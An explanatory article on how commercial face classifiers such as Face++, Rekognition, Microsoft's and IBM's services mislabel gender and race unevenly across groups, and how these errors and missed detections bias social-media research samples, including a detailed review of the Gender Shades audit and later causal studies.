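# Subgroup errors in commercial face-based gender and race classifiers, and their effect on research samples

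## What face-based classifiers do and why researchers use them

A face-based demographic classifier is software that assigns a gender, race or age category to a face in an image, without identifying the person. Technology companies offer such software as an online service that returns a short list of attributes for each photo a customer uploads. Two of the best known are Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, and Amazon's Rekognition. Since the mid-2010s, social scientists have used these services to add missing information to their data, mainly the gender and race of social-media users who had not stated them. Errors in the labels can therefore affect findings about what women tweet about or which group earns less. These errors are more common for some groups than others. An audit that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran in 2017 found services that were right about nine times in ten overall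 but wrong for about a third of darker-skinned women.

### Detection, classification and recognition

The first step is face detection, which determines whether an image contains a face and where it is. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, describes it as distinguishing a human face from other objects. If detection fails, the photo gets no label. Demographic classification then sorts the detected face into categories such as male or female. Face recognition is a separate task that identifies a person, for example to unlock a phone. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, makes this distinction in *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, where it uses "facial analysis" for finding faces and their attributes. Researchers are often less strict, and some write "facial recognition" when the software only classified gender.

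For a portrait of a woman of about thirty, a service might return something like this: face, 99.9; age, 26 to 34; female, 97; smiling, 88. AWS's *FaceDetail*, the reference page for Rekognition, includes a rectangle around the face, an age range, a gender, and entries for beard, glasses, open eyes and apparent emotion. It has no entry for race. Its "Confidence" entry is easy to misread. This is a score from 0 to 100 only for whether the rectangle contains a face rather than, in Amazon's example, a tree, so a photo can score 99.9 and still be assigned the wrong gender.

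Tools differ in the attributes they report. Face++ used to classify race as Asian, Black or White, but the company's current page, *Face Attributes*, lists age, gender, emotion and "beauty" and does not mention race. DeepFace, a software library, offers six racial categories, according to *FairDeFace* (2025), an audit of tools that disguise faces. Microsoft has retired gender classification from its face service, according to *Call the Detect API*.

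### Why researchers turned to photos

Twitter, the platform that researchers have studied most, never had a profile field for gender, age or race, which makes it hard to study differences between groups of users. A list of trending topics mostly reflects the largest group, and a health researcher cannot compare how Black and White patients describe a treatment without knowing each patient's race.

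Names are of limited help in inferring users' demographics. *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (Cesare, Grant and colleagues, 2017), a review of 91 studies, cites one that found a first name in only 64.2% of Twitter profiles. Surnames can hint at ethnicity, but their accuracy varies by group. *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users* (Golder, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) describes a surname-based method that was right for 94% of White users and 33% of Black users. Age is harder still, since estimating it from text usually requires a long history of tweets. Any text-based method also needs a separate model for each language.

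A photo avoids most of these problems. One request to Face++ returned gender, age and race together, whatever language the user wrote in, and Cesare and colleagues described the service as free. The alternative was to pay people to look at profiles, as Olteanu, Weber and Gatica-Perez (2016) did in *Characterizing the Demographics Behind the #BlackLivesMatter Movement*, with at least three crowdworkers judging each profile. They accepted the higher cost because they distrusted automated labels, which miss many users and get others wrong. They obtained labels for about 6,000 of the roughly 880,000 people who had used the hashtag.

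On its page about the *Gender* attribute, Amazon recommends using the label for aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of women on a social media platform. It warns customers against using the label to determine anyone's gender identity.

### A typical study: hashtags in New York

Ingmar Weber, one of the three who paid crowdworkers for the #BlackLivesMatter study, took the automated route in another. An and Weber (2016), in *#greysanatomy versus #yankees*, wanted to know what different demographic groups tweet about, and whether any group has topics of its own. Many later studies share their basic procedure:

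1. They searched Twitter's location field for terms such as "nyc", "brooklyn" and "queens", which produced 2.3 million accounts.
2. They kept the active ones: more than three months old, with at least ten tweets, one of them in the last three months. That left 767,300.
3. They sent the profile photos to Face++. It found a face in 49% of them and returned a gender, an age and a race for 377,410 users.
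4. They downloaded a year of tweets, from November 2014 to October 2015. Some accounts had vanished or gone private, so the final sample was 346,050 users and 157 million tweets.
5. They counted how many users in each group had used each hashtag, and ranked the hashtags by how sharply they separated a group from everybody else.

The most popular hashtags were much the same for every group, with #nyc at the top, but the rankings differed below that. #blacklivesmatter ranked fourth among users labeled African American and nineteenth among those labeled White. The hashtags that best distinguished women from men included #makeup and #greysanatomy (the television drama), while those that best distinguished men were mostly about sport, such as #knicks and #nfl. An and Weber concluded that an analysis of Twitter as a whole is likely to miss these differences.

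They acknowledged the method's weakness, calling their labels "noisy-at-individual but stable-in-aggregate", meaning that Face++ may misclassify individual users but the errors should matter little across hundreds of thousands. Almost all research of this kind relies on that assumption, which is reasonable if the errors are small and balanced. If the software misclassifies one group more often than another, or errs mostly in one direction, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

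An and Weber tested their labels against what people wrote about themselves. Among 2,433 users whose profile text contained a word such as "girl", "wife" or "mother", Face++ labeled 82% female. Among 2,033 with a word such as "boy", "husband" or "dad", it labeled 86% male. For users who stated an age, a quarter of the estimates fell within three years of it and three quarters within eleven. An and Weber published no such test for race. The hashtag #growingupblack was among the most distinctive for users labeled African American, and #asianamerican for those labeled Asian, so the race labels clearly carried information. But the error rate can't be inferred from the hashtags, because a classifier that got one user in four wrong could easily produce the same ones.

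### Three ways to score a classifier

What sort of number is that 82%? People loosely call it accuracy, but it answers a narrower question. Testing a classifier requires a reference label, which is the label that the tester treats as true. For An and Weber it was the word in the profile; it could also be a person's answer in a survey or an annotator's judgement. Suppose a tester has 100 faces with reference labels, 40 women and 60 men, and the classifier produces these (invented) results:

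| Reference label | Classifier: female | Classifier: male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Man | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

Aggregate accuracy is the share of all faces that received the correct label, whatever group they belong to. Here it is (32 + 58) / 100, or 90%.

Recall is the share of a category's true members that the classifier puts in that category. Calculated along each row, it is 32 / 40, or 80%, for women and 58 / 60, or 97%, for men.

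Precision, calculated down each column, is the share of people the classifier puts in a category who truly belong to it. It is 32 / 34, or 94%, for the female label and 58 / 66, or 88%, for the male label.

So the same classifier is 90% accurate, misses one woman in five, and is nearly always right when it returns "female". Researchers can use recall to check what share of women the classifier misses, and precision to check what share of the accounts it labels "female" belong to women. An and Weber's 82% and 86% are both recalls. Cesare and colleagues found that most studies of gender prediction reported accuracy, and cautioned that when one group is much larger than the rest, accuracy can mostly reflect how well the method does on that group.

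### How common the practice became

The best count for race comes from Golder and colleagues, who searched 17 databases up to May 2021 and found 67 studies that had inferred the race or ethnicity of Twitter users. Twelve had people read the profiles, 14 matched names or locations to census data, 24 built their own models, and 17 used ready-made software. Face++ was a common choice but not the standard one, used in 10 of those 17 studies, or about one in seven of all 67.

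A companion review, *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age* (O'Connor, Golder and colleagues, 2024), found 74 studies of Twitter users from 2017 onwards. Ten used ready-made software, six of them Face++. Some studies may appear in both reviews, so adding their counts could count some studies twice. But both reviews cover only Twitter, so they would miss an economist's study that ran the same software on photos from a marketplace.

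More worryingly, the reviews found that several studies did little or nothing to check the software's labels. Of the ten studies in O'Connor and colleagues' group, four did nothing to validate the labels. Of Golder and colleagues' ten, two did not measure performance and another four quoted the average confidence that Face++ reported for its race labels, about 86%. Confidence is a score that the software gives its own output, so it can't replace a comparison with reference labels. One of those four studies also made that comparison, using 100 pictures that people had labelled by hand, and got 79%.

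### After free Twitter data

In 2023 Twitter, now X, restricted free data collection. Some research tools stopped working, including MPI-SWS's *Who-Makes-Trends*, an application that accompanied a 2017 paper on the demographics behind trending topics. A study like An and Weber's, which began by gathering two million accounts, would now be much harder to do. Researchers have continued to label faces, using older data, newer software and different kinds of pictures.

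In *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, Lambin and Palikot (2026) studied drivers on BlaBlaCar, a French ridesharing platform, using profiles they had collected between 2017 and 2019. Their main finding is that new drivers from ethnic minorities earn 11.6% less than otherwise similar drivers, and that the gap nearly disappears as reviews accumulate. To identify minority drivers, they started with first names and then ran software on the photos. The software's only categories were White, Black, Asian and Latino, and it classified people of Arab origin as White, so they could use it only to find drivers of African origin whom the names had missed. Adding the photos raised the minority share of the sample from 11% to 14%, which means that more than a fifth of the drivers counted as minority were identified by the software.

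Newer work often uses a general-purpose AI model instead of a specialised service. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, gave OpenAI's models the profiles of 263 X users. With names, profile text and three tweets, the model got gender right for 97% of users and race for 80%. With the photo as well, the figures were 98% and 85%. These gains may not come from the photo alone, because the runs with photos used GPT-4o and the others used GPT-5. The sample was also easy to classify, since the researchers had replaced every user whose demographics looked ambiguous to them. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), three models looked up X accounts themselves, and all three guessed gender more accurately when the account had a profile picture.

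Other researchers now use classifiers to label computer-generated faces. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment on whether recognition errors differ by race and gender, used a classifier called FairFace to assign a race, gender and age to such faces. It then used the race labels to match its sample to the 2020 US census.

Audits of image generators do this on a larger scale. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, gave three generators 150 prompts, such as "a person from Baltimore", a hundred times each. They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash give each of the some 45,000 images a hard label, meaning a single racial category with no probabilities for the alternatives, and compared the totals with census figures. On a sample of 300 images,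 two members of the team agreed with each other slightly more than with Gemini (0.79 against 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three fell to 0.46 on a related measure, and Gemini tended to choose Hispanic for faces that the two people considered White.

Mucher and colleagues found that one generator, Google's Imagen 4 Fast, produced too many Hispanic people for prompts that named a place, but Gemini's tendency to mislabel people as Hispanic would inflate that count. Their comparison between generators is more reliable, provided that Gemini makes this mistake equally often with all three.

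## Which accounts receive a label

About half of the New York users in An and Weber's study got no label. Most of the reasons have to do with the user, so labeled users may differ from unlabeled ones. Some users never upload a photo, or have replaced it since the researchers saved its link. Others use a photo of a dog, or of several friends without indicating which one owns the account. The software also fails to detect some users' faces. Some accounts get a label based on someone else's face, such as when a user posts a picture of a film star and is assigned the film star's gender and race.

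### What profile pictures contain

Jung, An and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures*, used Face++ on the profile pictures of 10,309 Twitter users who had retweeted or replied to one large media company with a worldwide audience. Face++ found at least one face in 3,566 of the pictures (34.6%). It found several faces in 389 of those, which left 3,177 pictures with exactly one. While checking these by hand, the team found that 775 of the users had already changed their picture.

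The team looked at the remaining 2,402, and at 2,488 of the pictures in which Face++ had found no face:

| Face++ result | What people saw in the picture | Pictures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One face | One person who could be the account holder | 2,039 | 85% |
| One face | Several people | 180 | 7% |
| One face | A fictional character, such as Superman | 121 | 5% |
| One face | A celebrity or a meme | 62 | 3% |
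| No face | No face | 1,800 | 72% |
| No face | Probably the account holder | 688 | 28% |

Jung and colleagues put the share of plausible account holders at about 80%, though their own counts give 85%. Either figure is best read as an upper limit, because a checker can rule out a picture of Superman but not one of the user's sister.

The last row of the table, 27.6% before rounding, is more worrying because these people showed themselves and still got no label. In 250 of the 688 pictures, only half the face was visible. Another 121 people wore glasses, 85 wore sunglasses, 50 had a very small face, 36 had their back to the camera, and 24 were lying down. In 59 pictures, the whole face was recognisable, but Face++ missed it for no obvious reason.

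If the checked pictures are typical of the rest, about 2,700 of the 10,309 users had a picture of themselves in which Face++ found one face, and about 1,860 had a picture of themselves in which it found none. The software would then have returned nothing for roughly four in ten of the users who had a picture of themselves. Not all of these misses are the software's fault, because some of the pictures don't show the person's face, such as those taken from behind.

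Another detector, the fast BlazeFace, made the opposite mistake, often detecting human faces where there were none. In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) collected 15 million Twitter profile pictures in March 2023, excluding users who had never set one, and labelled a random thousand by hand. BlazeFace detected a face in 92% of the pictures that contained a human face, but also in 43% of those that didn't, nearly always because they showed a drawing, an animal or a statue. Face++ seems to have been much stricter. Jung and colleagues' counts imply that it detected a face in only about 3% of pictures without a human face. The comparison is rough, and the samples are six years apart, but it suggests that a researcher who switches to a more sensitive detector may add accounts with cartoon pictures as well as accounts with real faces.

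AI-generated portraits were too rare to matter when researchers counted them. Ricker and colleagues found them on 0.052% of accounts, and Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% of active users had them. Both teams searched only for images from one older family of generators, so these figures are weak evidence of how common images from newer generators are.

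### From 6.3 million users to 1.7 million

Messias, Vikatos and Benevenuto (2017) needed a far larger sample for *White, Man, and Highly Followed* because they wanted to know whether gender and race affect how many followers a user has. They started with people who had tweeted between July and September 2016 and whose time zone and stated location suggested that they lived in the United States. In December they collected these users' profile pictures.

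| Stage | Users left | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Active users, probably in the US | 6,286,477 | 100% |
| Had a picture and had not changed it | 1,968,643 | 31% |
| Face++ found exactly one face | 1,670,863 | 27% |

Most of the missing accounts were lost before Face++ processed any pictures. A new profile picture on Twitter gets a new web address, so the saved link stopped working if a user had changed pictures since it was collected. Messias and colleagues don't separate these users from those who had no picture. The distinction matters because downloading the pictures on the day of collection would keep the first group in the sample but wouldn't help with the second.

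Only 15% of the pictures submitted in the final stage failed to produce a label, compared with 69% in Jung and colleagues' sample and about half in An and Weber's. Messias and colleagues don't explain the low rate. American users may post portraits more often than the worldwide audience of a media company, which might explain the gap with Jung and colleagues' sample but not with An and Weber's, whose users were also American. Some pictures without a usable face may already have been among the 4.3 million discarded earlier. The total is more plausible than the split between stages, because about one user in four ended up with a label, close to the 31% of Jung and colleagues' users whose picture had exactly one detectable face.

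Percentages from the 1.67 million accounts therefore describe people who kept the same picture for several months and whose picture showed one detectable face. Whether they also describe American Twitter users depends on whether men and women, or Black and White users, dropped out at the same rate. Messias and colleagues could not check this because they had no gender or race data for those who dropped out.

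### Whether detection fails more often for some groups

Researchers can at least test the software's part in the losses by giving it photos of people whose group they already know. These photos are often better than profile pictures, which can be small, dark or blurred. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) studied how poor image quality affects Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's services. They took 66,662 photos from four public collections and made 75 damaged copies of each, using 15 kinds of damage (such as blur, snow and digital noise) at five levels of severity. They counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces in a damaged copy than in the original.

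One of the collections consists of video frames of people who had stated their own gender and age. Annotators had rated their skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step scale from dermatology, and had also rated the lighting. Average error rates in that collection were:

| Fewer errors | More errors |
|---|---|
| Lighter skin: 8.5% | Darker skin: 9.7% |
| Women: 8.9% | Men: 9.6% |
| Bright light: 7.8% | Dim light: 12.5% |

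Each additional ten years of age also raised the likelihood of an error by 2.3% in this collection. In another collection, the odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest. Errors also varied with the combination of age, gender and skin tone. Among men aged 19 to 45, darker-skinned men had 35% more errors than lighter-skinned men.

Dim light had a larger effect than skin tone or gender. So even software that worked equally well for every group on pictures of the same quality could leave more of one group's accounts unlabeled, if that group's pictures tended to be darker or blurrier.

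These figures show how easily damage to a photo disrupts face detection, and for whom. They don't measure the share of people whom a service would miss on Twitter, because Dooley and colleagues treated the result for the undamaged photo as the truth. A face that the service missed in the original therefore never counted as an error, while an extra face falsely detected in the damaged version did.

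The finding about men has held up fairly well, though it is surprising because gender classifiers make more mistakes on women. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, added three academic detectors and a stricter measure that also compares the position of the face. Detection was worse for men in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and photo collection, and worse for women in four. The team guessed that hair might make a woman's head take up more of the picture, but had no data to test this. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022) also found lower detection rates for men across several non-commercial detectors. It reported that further training on a set balanced by skin tone cut one detector's skin-tone gap from 8.44% to 5.60%. If the pattern carries over to profile pictures, men would be more likely to get no label, while women would be more likely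 to get a wrong one.

Face++ itself has been studied less on this point. *No Walk in the Park* (Mashhadi, Winder and colleagues, 2020) ran it on Instagram and Flickr photos from ten Seattle parks and compared its counts of people with those of crowdworkers for 500 of the photos. Face++ was about twice as likely to count too few people if the photo included children. An earlier analysis by the same team, *Quantifying Biases in Social Media Analysis of Recreation in Urban Parks*, reported that Face++ undercounted in 45% of the photos, and that children made up 31% of the people in those photos, compared with 13% in the photos it counted correctly. The team found no significant effect of race.

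Neither result is strong evidence about Twitter. Face++ did badly on pictures of group activities, and children often appear in pictures of sports events, so the apparent effect of age could be partly due to crowds. A sample of 500 could also miss a modest difference by race. In the later analysis, the gap between White and non-White visitors was small when the team included every miscount and larger when it ignored the smaller ones.

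Other tests suggest that detection is uneven. Jain and Parsheera (2021), in *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, tried four commercial tools on Indian faces and found that detection error rates varied by tool. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, introduced FHIBE, a dataset that Sony AI built for testing bias. According to the team's post *FHIBE*, models tended to do better on younger and lighter-skinned people, but the results depended on the model and the task. A Twitter study would need the rates at which Face++ detects men and women, or Black and White users, in their own profile pictures, and none of these experiments provides them.

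### How unequal losses change a sample

The effect on a sample is simple to calculate once the rates are known. A group's share of the labelled accounts is:

> (its true share × its probability of getting a label) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, 20% of which belong to people over 50. Suppose also that older users post fewer portraits, so 25% of them get a label, compared with 40% of younger users. The labelled sample then contains 2,000 × 0.25 = 500 older users and 8,000 × 0.40 = 3,200 younger ones. Older users make up 500 / 3,700, or 13.5%, of this sample, instead of 20%. Their share would be the same even if the software estimated every age perfectly or the study started with ten million accounts.

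The probabilities of getting a label affect the sample's composition only through their ratio. If 5% of older and 8% of younger users got a label, the sample would be one fifth the size, but the older group's share would still be 13.5%. The fraction of accounts a study labels, whether one in four or nine in ten, therefore doesn't by itself show whether the sample is biased.

Suppose that every error in the video frames that Dooley and colleagues damaged had been a missed face, so that the services detected 90.3% of darker-skinned people and 91.5% of lighter-skinned people. If darker-skinned people make up 20% of users and nothing else differs, the formula gives them 19.8% of the labelled sample, which is a small error for most purposes. But the probability of getting a label is the product of the probabilities at several steps: having a picture, keeping it, showing one's own face in it, being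 alone, and then being detected. In the samples of Jung and colleagues and Messias and colleagues, far more accounts dropped out at the earlier steps than because the software missed a face. Modest differences between groups in what they choose to post, which neither team measured, could therefore distort a sample more than the detector does.

Even if a sample contains the right number of older people, the labelled ones may misrepresent their group, because those who post a clear portrait may tweet about different things from those who post a picture of their dog.

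### Why accuracy audits miss the problem

Audits of classifiers usually measure how often the labels are correct, so they can miss faces that receive no label. For example, a test might use 100 photos from each of two groups. The software detects every face in the first group and labels 95 correctly. In the second group, it detects 80 faces and labels 76 correctly. An auditor who leaves out the undetected faces will report 95% accuracy for both groups and conclude that the software treats them equally, even though it correctly labeled only 76% of all the photos in the second group.

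Auditors can also avoid the problem of undetected faces by cropping each photo to the face before the test. This makes sense for studying classification alone, but it barely tests the detector. Dooley and colleagues complained in 2022 that many audits examine later stages, such as recognition or gender prediction, but few examine detection.

Counting undetected faces in audits would only partly show how often each group goes unlabeled. Auditors choose photos that contain a face, so their tests can't measure how many women on Twitter, for example, use a picture of a cat. Measuring this requires a list of users whose gender or race is known from another source, such as survey respondents who have shared their account names, whether or not they have a usable picture. A researcher could send all of their pictures to the service and count how many in each group receive a label.

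## Gender errors by skin tone in the 2017 audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured how often three commercial services assigned the wrong gender to faces they detected, comparing women and men with lighter and darker skin. Earlier tests had found more errors on women. In 2015, NIST, the US standards institute, tested nine algorithms, and all were less accurate on women's faces, by 1.8% to 12.5%. But NIST could study ethnicity only through country of origin, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

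### Portraits from six parliaments

The test sets in use at the time contained few darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled two of these sets by skin type and found that darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4% of Adience, a set of Flickr photos. A classifier could misclassify all of these women and still score above 90%.

For a more even mix of genders and skin tones, the audit used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament: 437 from South Africa, 349 from Sweden, 197 from Finland, 149 from Senegal, 75 from Rwanda and 63 from Iceland. All six parliaments ranked high for their share of women, and the countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin tones. Governments had already published the photos, which avoided most privacy problems.

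Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, provided the reference labels. They judged gender from each politician's name, title (such as Mr or Ms) and appearance in the photo. They also rated skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, and a dermatologist decided the final skin ratings. Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", because a rating based on a photo can easily be one step off. They preferred skin type to race because people who identify as Black vary widely in skin tone and racial categories differ between countries.

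### Error rates for the four groups

In April and May 2017, the auditors sent the portraits to Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Face++. They included Face++, the only Chinese service, because earlier research had found that face recognition systems developed in Asian and Western countries each did better on their own populations. All three services returned a label of male or female, and only IBM added a confidence score. No company disclosed what photos it had trained its software on.

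The table gives the share of each group that each service labelled with the wrong gender:

| Group | Share of benchmark | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

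Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the service. Testing for gender and skin tone separately would have hidden much of this disparity. Face++ misclassified 21.3% of all women, but its error rate was 6.0% for lighter-skinned women and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Among men, Face++ had almost the same error rate for both skin tone groups, while IBM misclassified darker-skinned men much more often than lighter-skinned men.

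The benchmark contains about 271 darker-skinned women, so chance alone could move the Face++ error rate for this group by about six percentage points either way. The difference between Face++ and IBM on these women is therefore meaningless, but variation of that size is far too small to explain the gap between these women and everyone else.

Microsoft's 6.0% error rate for darker-skinned men is less certain than the other numbers in the table. Buolamwini's master's thesis, also called *Gender Shades* (2017), reported the same test using an earlier set of labels. Most of its error rates are within two or three points of the published ones, but it gives this one as 1.7%. Revised skin ratings can't explain the difference, because Microsoft's rate for men of all skin types also rose, from 0.9% in the thesis to 2.6% in the paper.

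### A check on photo quality

The portraits from the European parliaments were generally sharper than those from Africa and varied less in pose, so differences in photo quality could have caused the differences in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru tested this possibility with the South African portraits, which were about as sharp as the European ones and had the most consistent pose and lighting of the six sets. South Africa's parliament also had enough lighter-skinned members for a comparison within one country.

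| South African group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 154 | 23.8% | 36.0% | 33.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 192 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 27 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 64 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The gap was as large as in the full benchmark, so differences between the parliaments' photos can't be the main reason for it. The evidence is weakest for lighter-skinned women, because there were only 27 of them. None were misclassified, but the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 11%. Even that is less than half the lowest rate for darker-skinned women.

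Photo quality may still matter in other ways. Camera settings often favour lighter skin, so two people photographed in the same light may not come out equally well. The country figures in Buolamwini's thesis also suggest that photo quality, or something else that differs between countries, affected the results for men. IBM mislabelled 24% of Senegalese men and 21% of Rwandan men but only 6% of darker-skinned South African men. Its error rates for darker-skinned women varied much less, from 33% in South Africa to 40% in Rwanda.

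### Two measures that appear to be swapped

Buolamwini and Gebru call their main measure "positive predictive value" (PPV), another name for precision. They also list a "true positive rate" (TPR), another name for recall. The numbers only make sense if the two labels have been swapped.

For women, Microsoft's PPV in the paper is 89.3% and its TPR 96.5%. The paper defines the error rate as 100% minus PPV, which gives 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. Suppose these are the shares of women and men whom Microsoft mislabelled. With 566 women and 704 men, the precision of the female label would then be:

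> women labelled female: 566 × 0.893 = 505.4
>
> men labelled female: 704 × 0.026 = 18.3
>
> precision: 505.4 ÷ (505.4 + 18.3) = 96.5%

The paper lists this exact figure as the TPR. The mismatch is even clearer in the South African results. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled no South African men, so everyone it labelled female was a woman, and the precision (PPV) of that label must be 100%. But the paper gives a PPV of 76.2% for darker-skinned South African women and lists the 100% as the TPR.

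Buolamwini's thesis supports the same reading. It explicitly says that Microsoft's classifier labeled 10.5% of the women as male, and calls this the female error rate. Buolamwini and Gebru also write that the high TPRs for women mean a female label is more likely to be correct than a male one, which describes precision.

The swap doesn't undermine the audit's main finding. The error rates are the shares of each group that got the wrong label, which is how most readers would understand them anyway. But a researcher who took "PPV" literally would conclude that a third of the darker-skinned people Face++ labelled female were men. The real figure is about 1%, and it's the male label that is unreliable:

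> darker-skinned men labelled male: 318 × 0.993 = 315.8
>
> darker-skinned women labelled male: 271 × 0.345 = 93.5
>
> precision: 315.8 ÷ (315.8 + 93.5) = 77%

Nearly one in four of the darker-skinned people whom Face++ labelled male were women, compared with about 7% of the lighter-skinned people it labelled male. A researcher who used these labels to select darker-skinned men would therefore get a sample that included many women. A sample of darker-skinned women selected the same way would contain almost no men, but it would leave out a third of the women.

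The re-analysis *Are positive predictive values (PPV) a good criterion?* found the same pattern in the audit data. The services labelled more people male than there were men, and Face++ overcounted men the most. For most skin types, the male label was wrong more often than the female label.

The male label's precision of 77% can't be assumed for other samples, because it depends on the proportion of women, some of whom are mislabeled as men. Women made up 46% of the darker-skinned people in the benchmark. If they made up 60% in another sample, the same error rates would lower the label's precision to 66%.

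### Whether skin tone itself causes the errors

The audit compared groups that differed in more than skin tone. Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that darker skin may be associated with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman or man, that were rare in the photos used to train the services. Later researchers tried to separate these explanations.

The most direct test of skin tone's effect is to change it in a photo and leave everything else alone. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues did this with IBM's own service in the IBM Research study *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). They couldn't use the original benchmark because of its terms of use, so they rebuilt it with 1,204 photos from the same six parliaments. The August 2018 version of the service scored each face from 0 (female) to 1 (male). It labelled 82.5% of the darker-skinned women correctly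 and at least 98.5% of every other group.

The researchers lightened the darker-skinned women's faces in two ways. The first shifted the brightness of all skin pixels by the same amount. The second adjusted the spread of brightness to match a lighter face, which looked more realistic. Lightening barely changed the score for most women. The change was no more than 0.1 for 87% of them with the first method and 77% with the second. Darkening the lighter-skinned women's faces had even less effect, producing at most two new errors among 296 women.

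Muthukumar and colleagues slightly overstated their result when they concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. Before lightening, the service mislabelled about 35 of the 212 darker-skinned women. The simple lightening method corrected five of these errors, and the realistic method corrected nine, or roughly a quarter. The realistic method also moved the average score slightly towards female, by more than chance would easily explain. A later paper by Muthukumar (2019), *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, more carefully calls the results "initial evidence" that skin type alone doesn't drive the gap.

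### Hair and make-up

Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that most of the darker-skinned women whom IBM's service mislabelled had short hair. They sorted all the women by hair length and found these accuracy rates:

| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 75% | 92% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 90% | 99.5% |

Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women in the photos (72%) than among the lighter-skinned women (46%), which accounts for about four points of the fifteen-point gap in accuracy between the two groups. The figures in the table imply an accuracy of about 80% for darker-skinned women overall and 95% for lighter-skinned women. If only 46% of the darker-skinned women had had short hair, their accuracy would have been about 84%.

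To test whether the gap depends on hair, they trained new classifiers on faces cropped to remove it. One version correctly classified 66% of darker-skinned women and 81% of lighter-skinned women, and another 82% and 98%. So software can do worse on darker-skinned women even when hair is cropped out. This doesn't show how much IBM's service relied on hair, since these were different classifiers.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, attributed a much larger role to hair. The team, from MIT and Amazon's cloud division, used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces. The faces in each set differed in skin tone, hair length and gender, and were otherwise as similar as the generator could make them. Paid annotators rated every face, and the team counted an error when a classifier disagreed with the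 gender the annotators saw.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two classifiers that they had trained, each on a different collection of photos. On a copy of the parliamentary benchmark, both did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial services had. On the matched artificial faces, skin tone had a negligible effect. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair, and age, facial hair and make-up also affected the errors. Balakrishnan and colleagues argued that, in the parliamentary photos, a problem with short-haired women looks like a problem with darker-skinned women. They recommended training classifiers on more short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

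There are good reasons not to accept their conclusion fully. When their generator turned a darker-skinned man into a woman, it tended to add earrings, which could have helped the classifiers and hidden an effect of skin tone. The generator had also learned mostly from photos of lighter-skinned people. Most importantly, changing only the skin tone of an artificial face isolates the effect of colour, but real groups also differ in other features. For IBM's classifier, a gap of 15 points remained between darker- and lighter-skinned women with short hair.

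Make-up may also contribute to the errors. Muthukumar and colleagues looked for the smallest part of each face that was enough for a classifier to return the same label. For women, these parts were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up. They suspected that the classifier had learned this from its training photos of celebrities. The method shows what is enough for a female label, but not why a particular woman does not get one. They also applied it to a simpler classifier of their own.

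### Training data and face shape

The usual explanation for the gap is that developers trained their software on too few darker-skinned women. It's plausible, but nobody outside the companies could check it for the three services, and the evidence from other classifiers is mixed.

Buolamwini's thesis includes an early result suggesting that equal numbers of photos from two groups may not be enough to make their error rates similar. The thesis tested a fourth, non-commercial classifier associated with the Adience photos, in which lighter-skinned women and men are about equally common. That classifier mislabelled 31% of lighter-skinned women and only 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

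Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, trained five kinds of neural network on FairFace, a photo collection designed to balance seven racial groups. Four of the networks correctly labelled 80% to 84% of Black women, compared with 90% to 94% of White women. The fifth did badly on women of every race. Training on roughly equal numbers of photos from each racial group therefore didn't close the gap.

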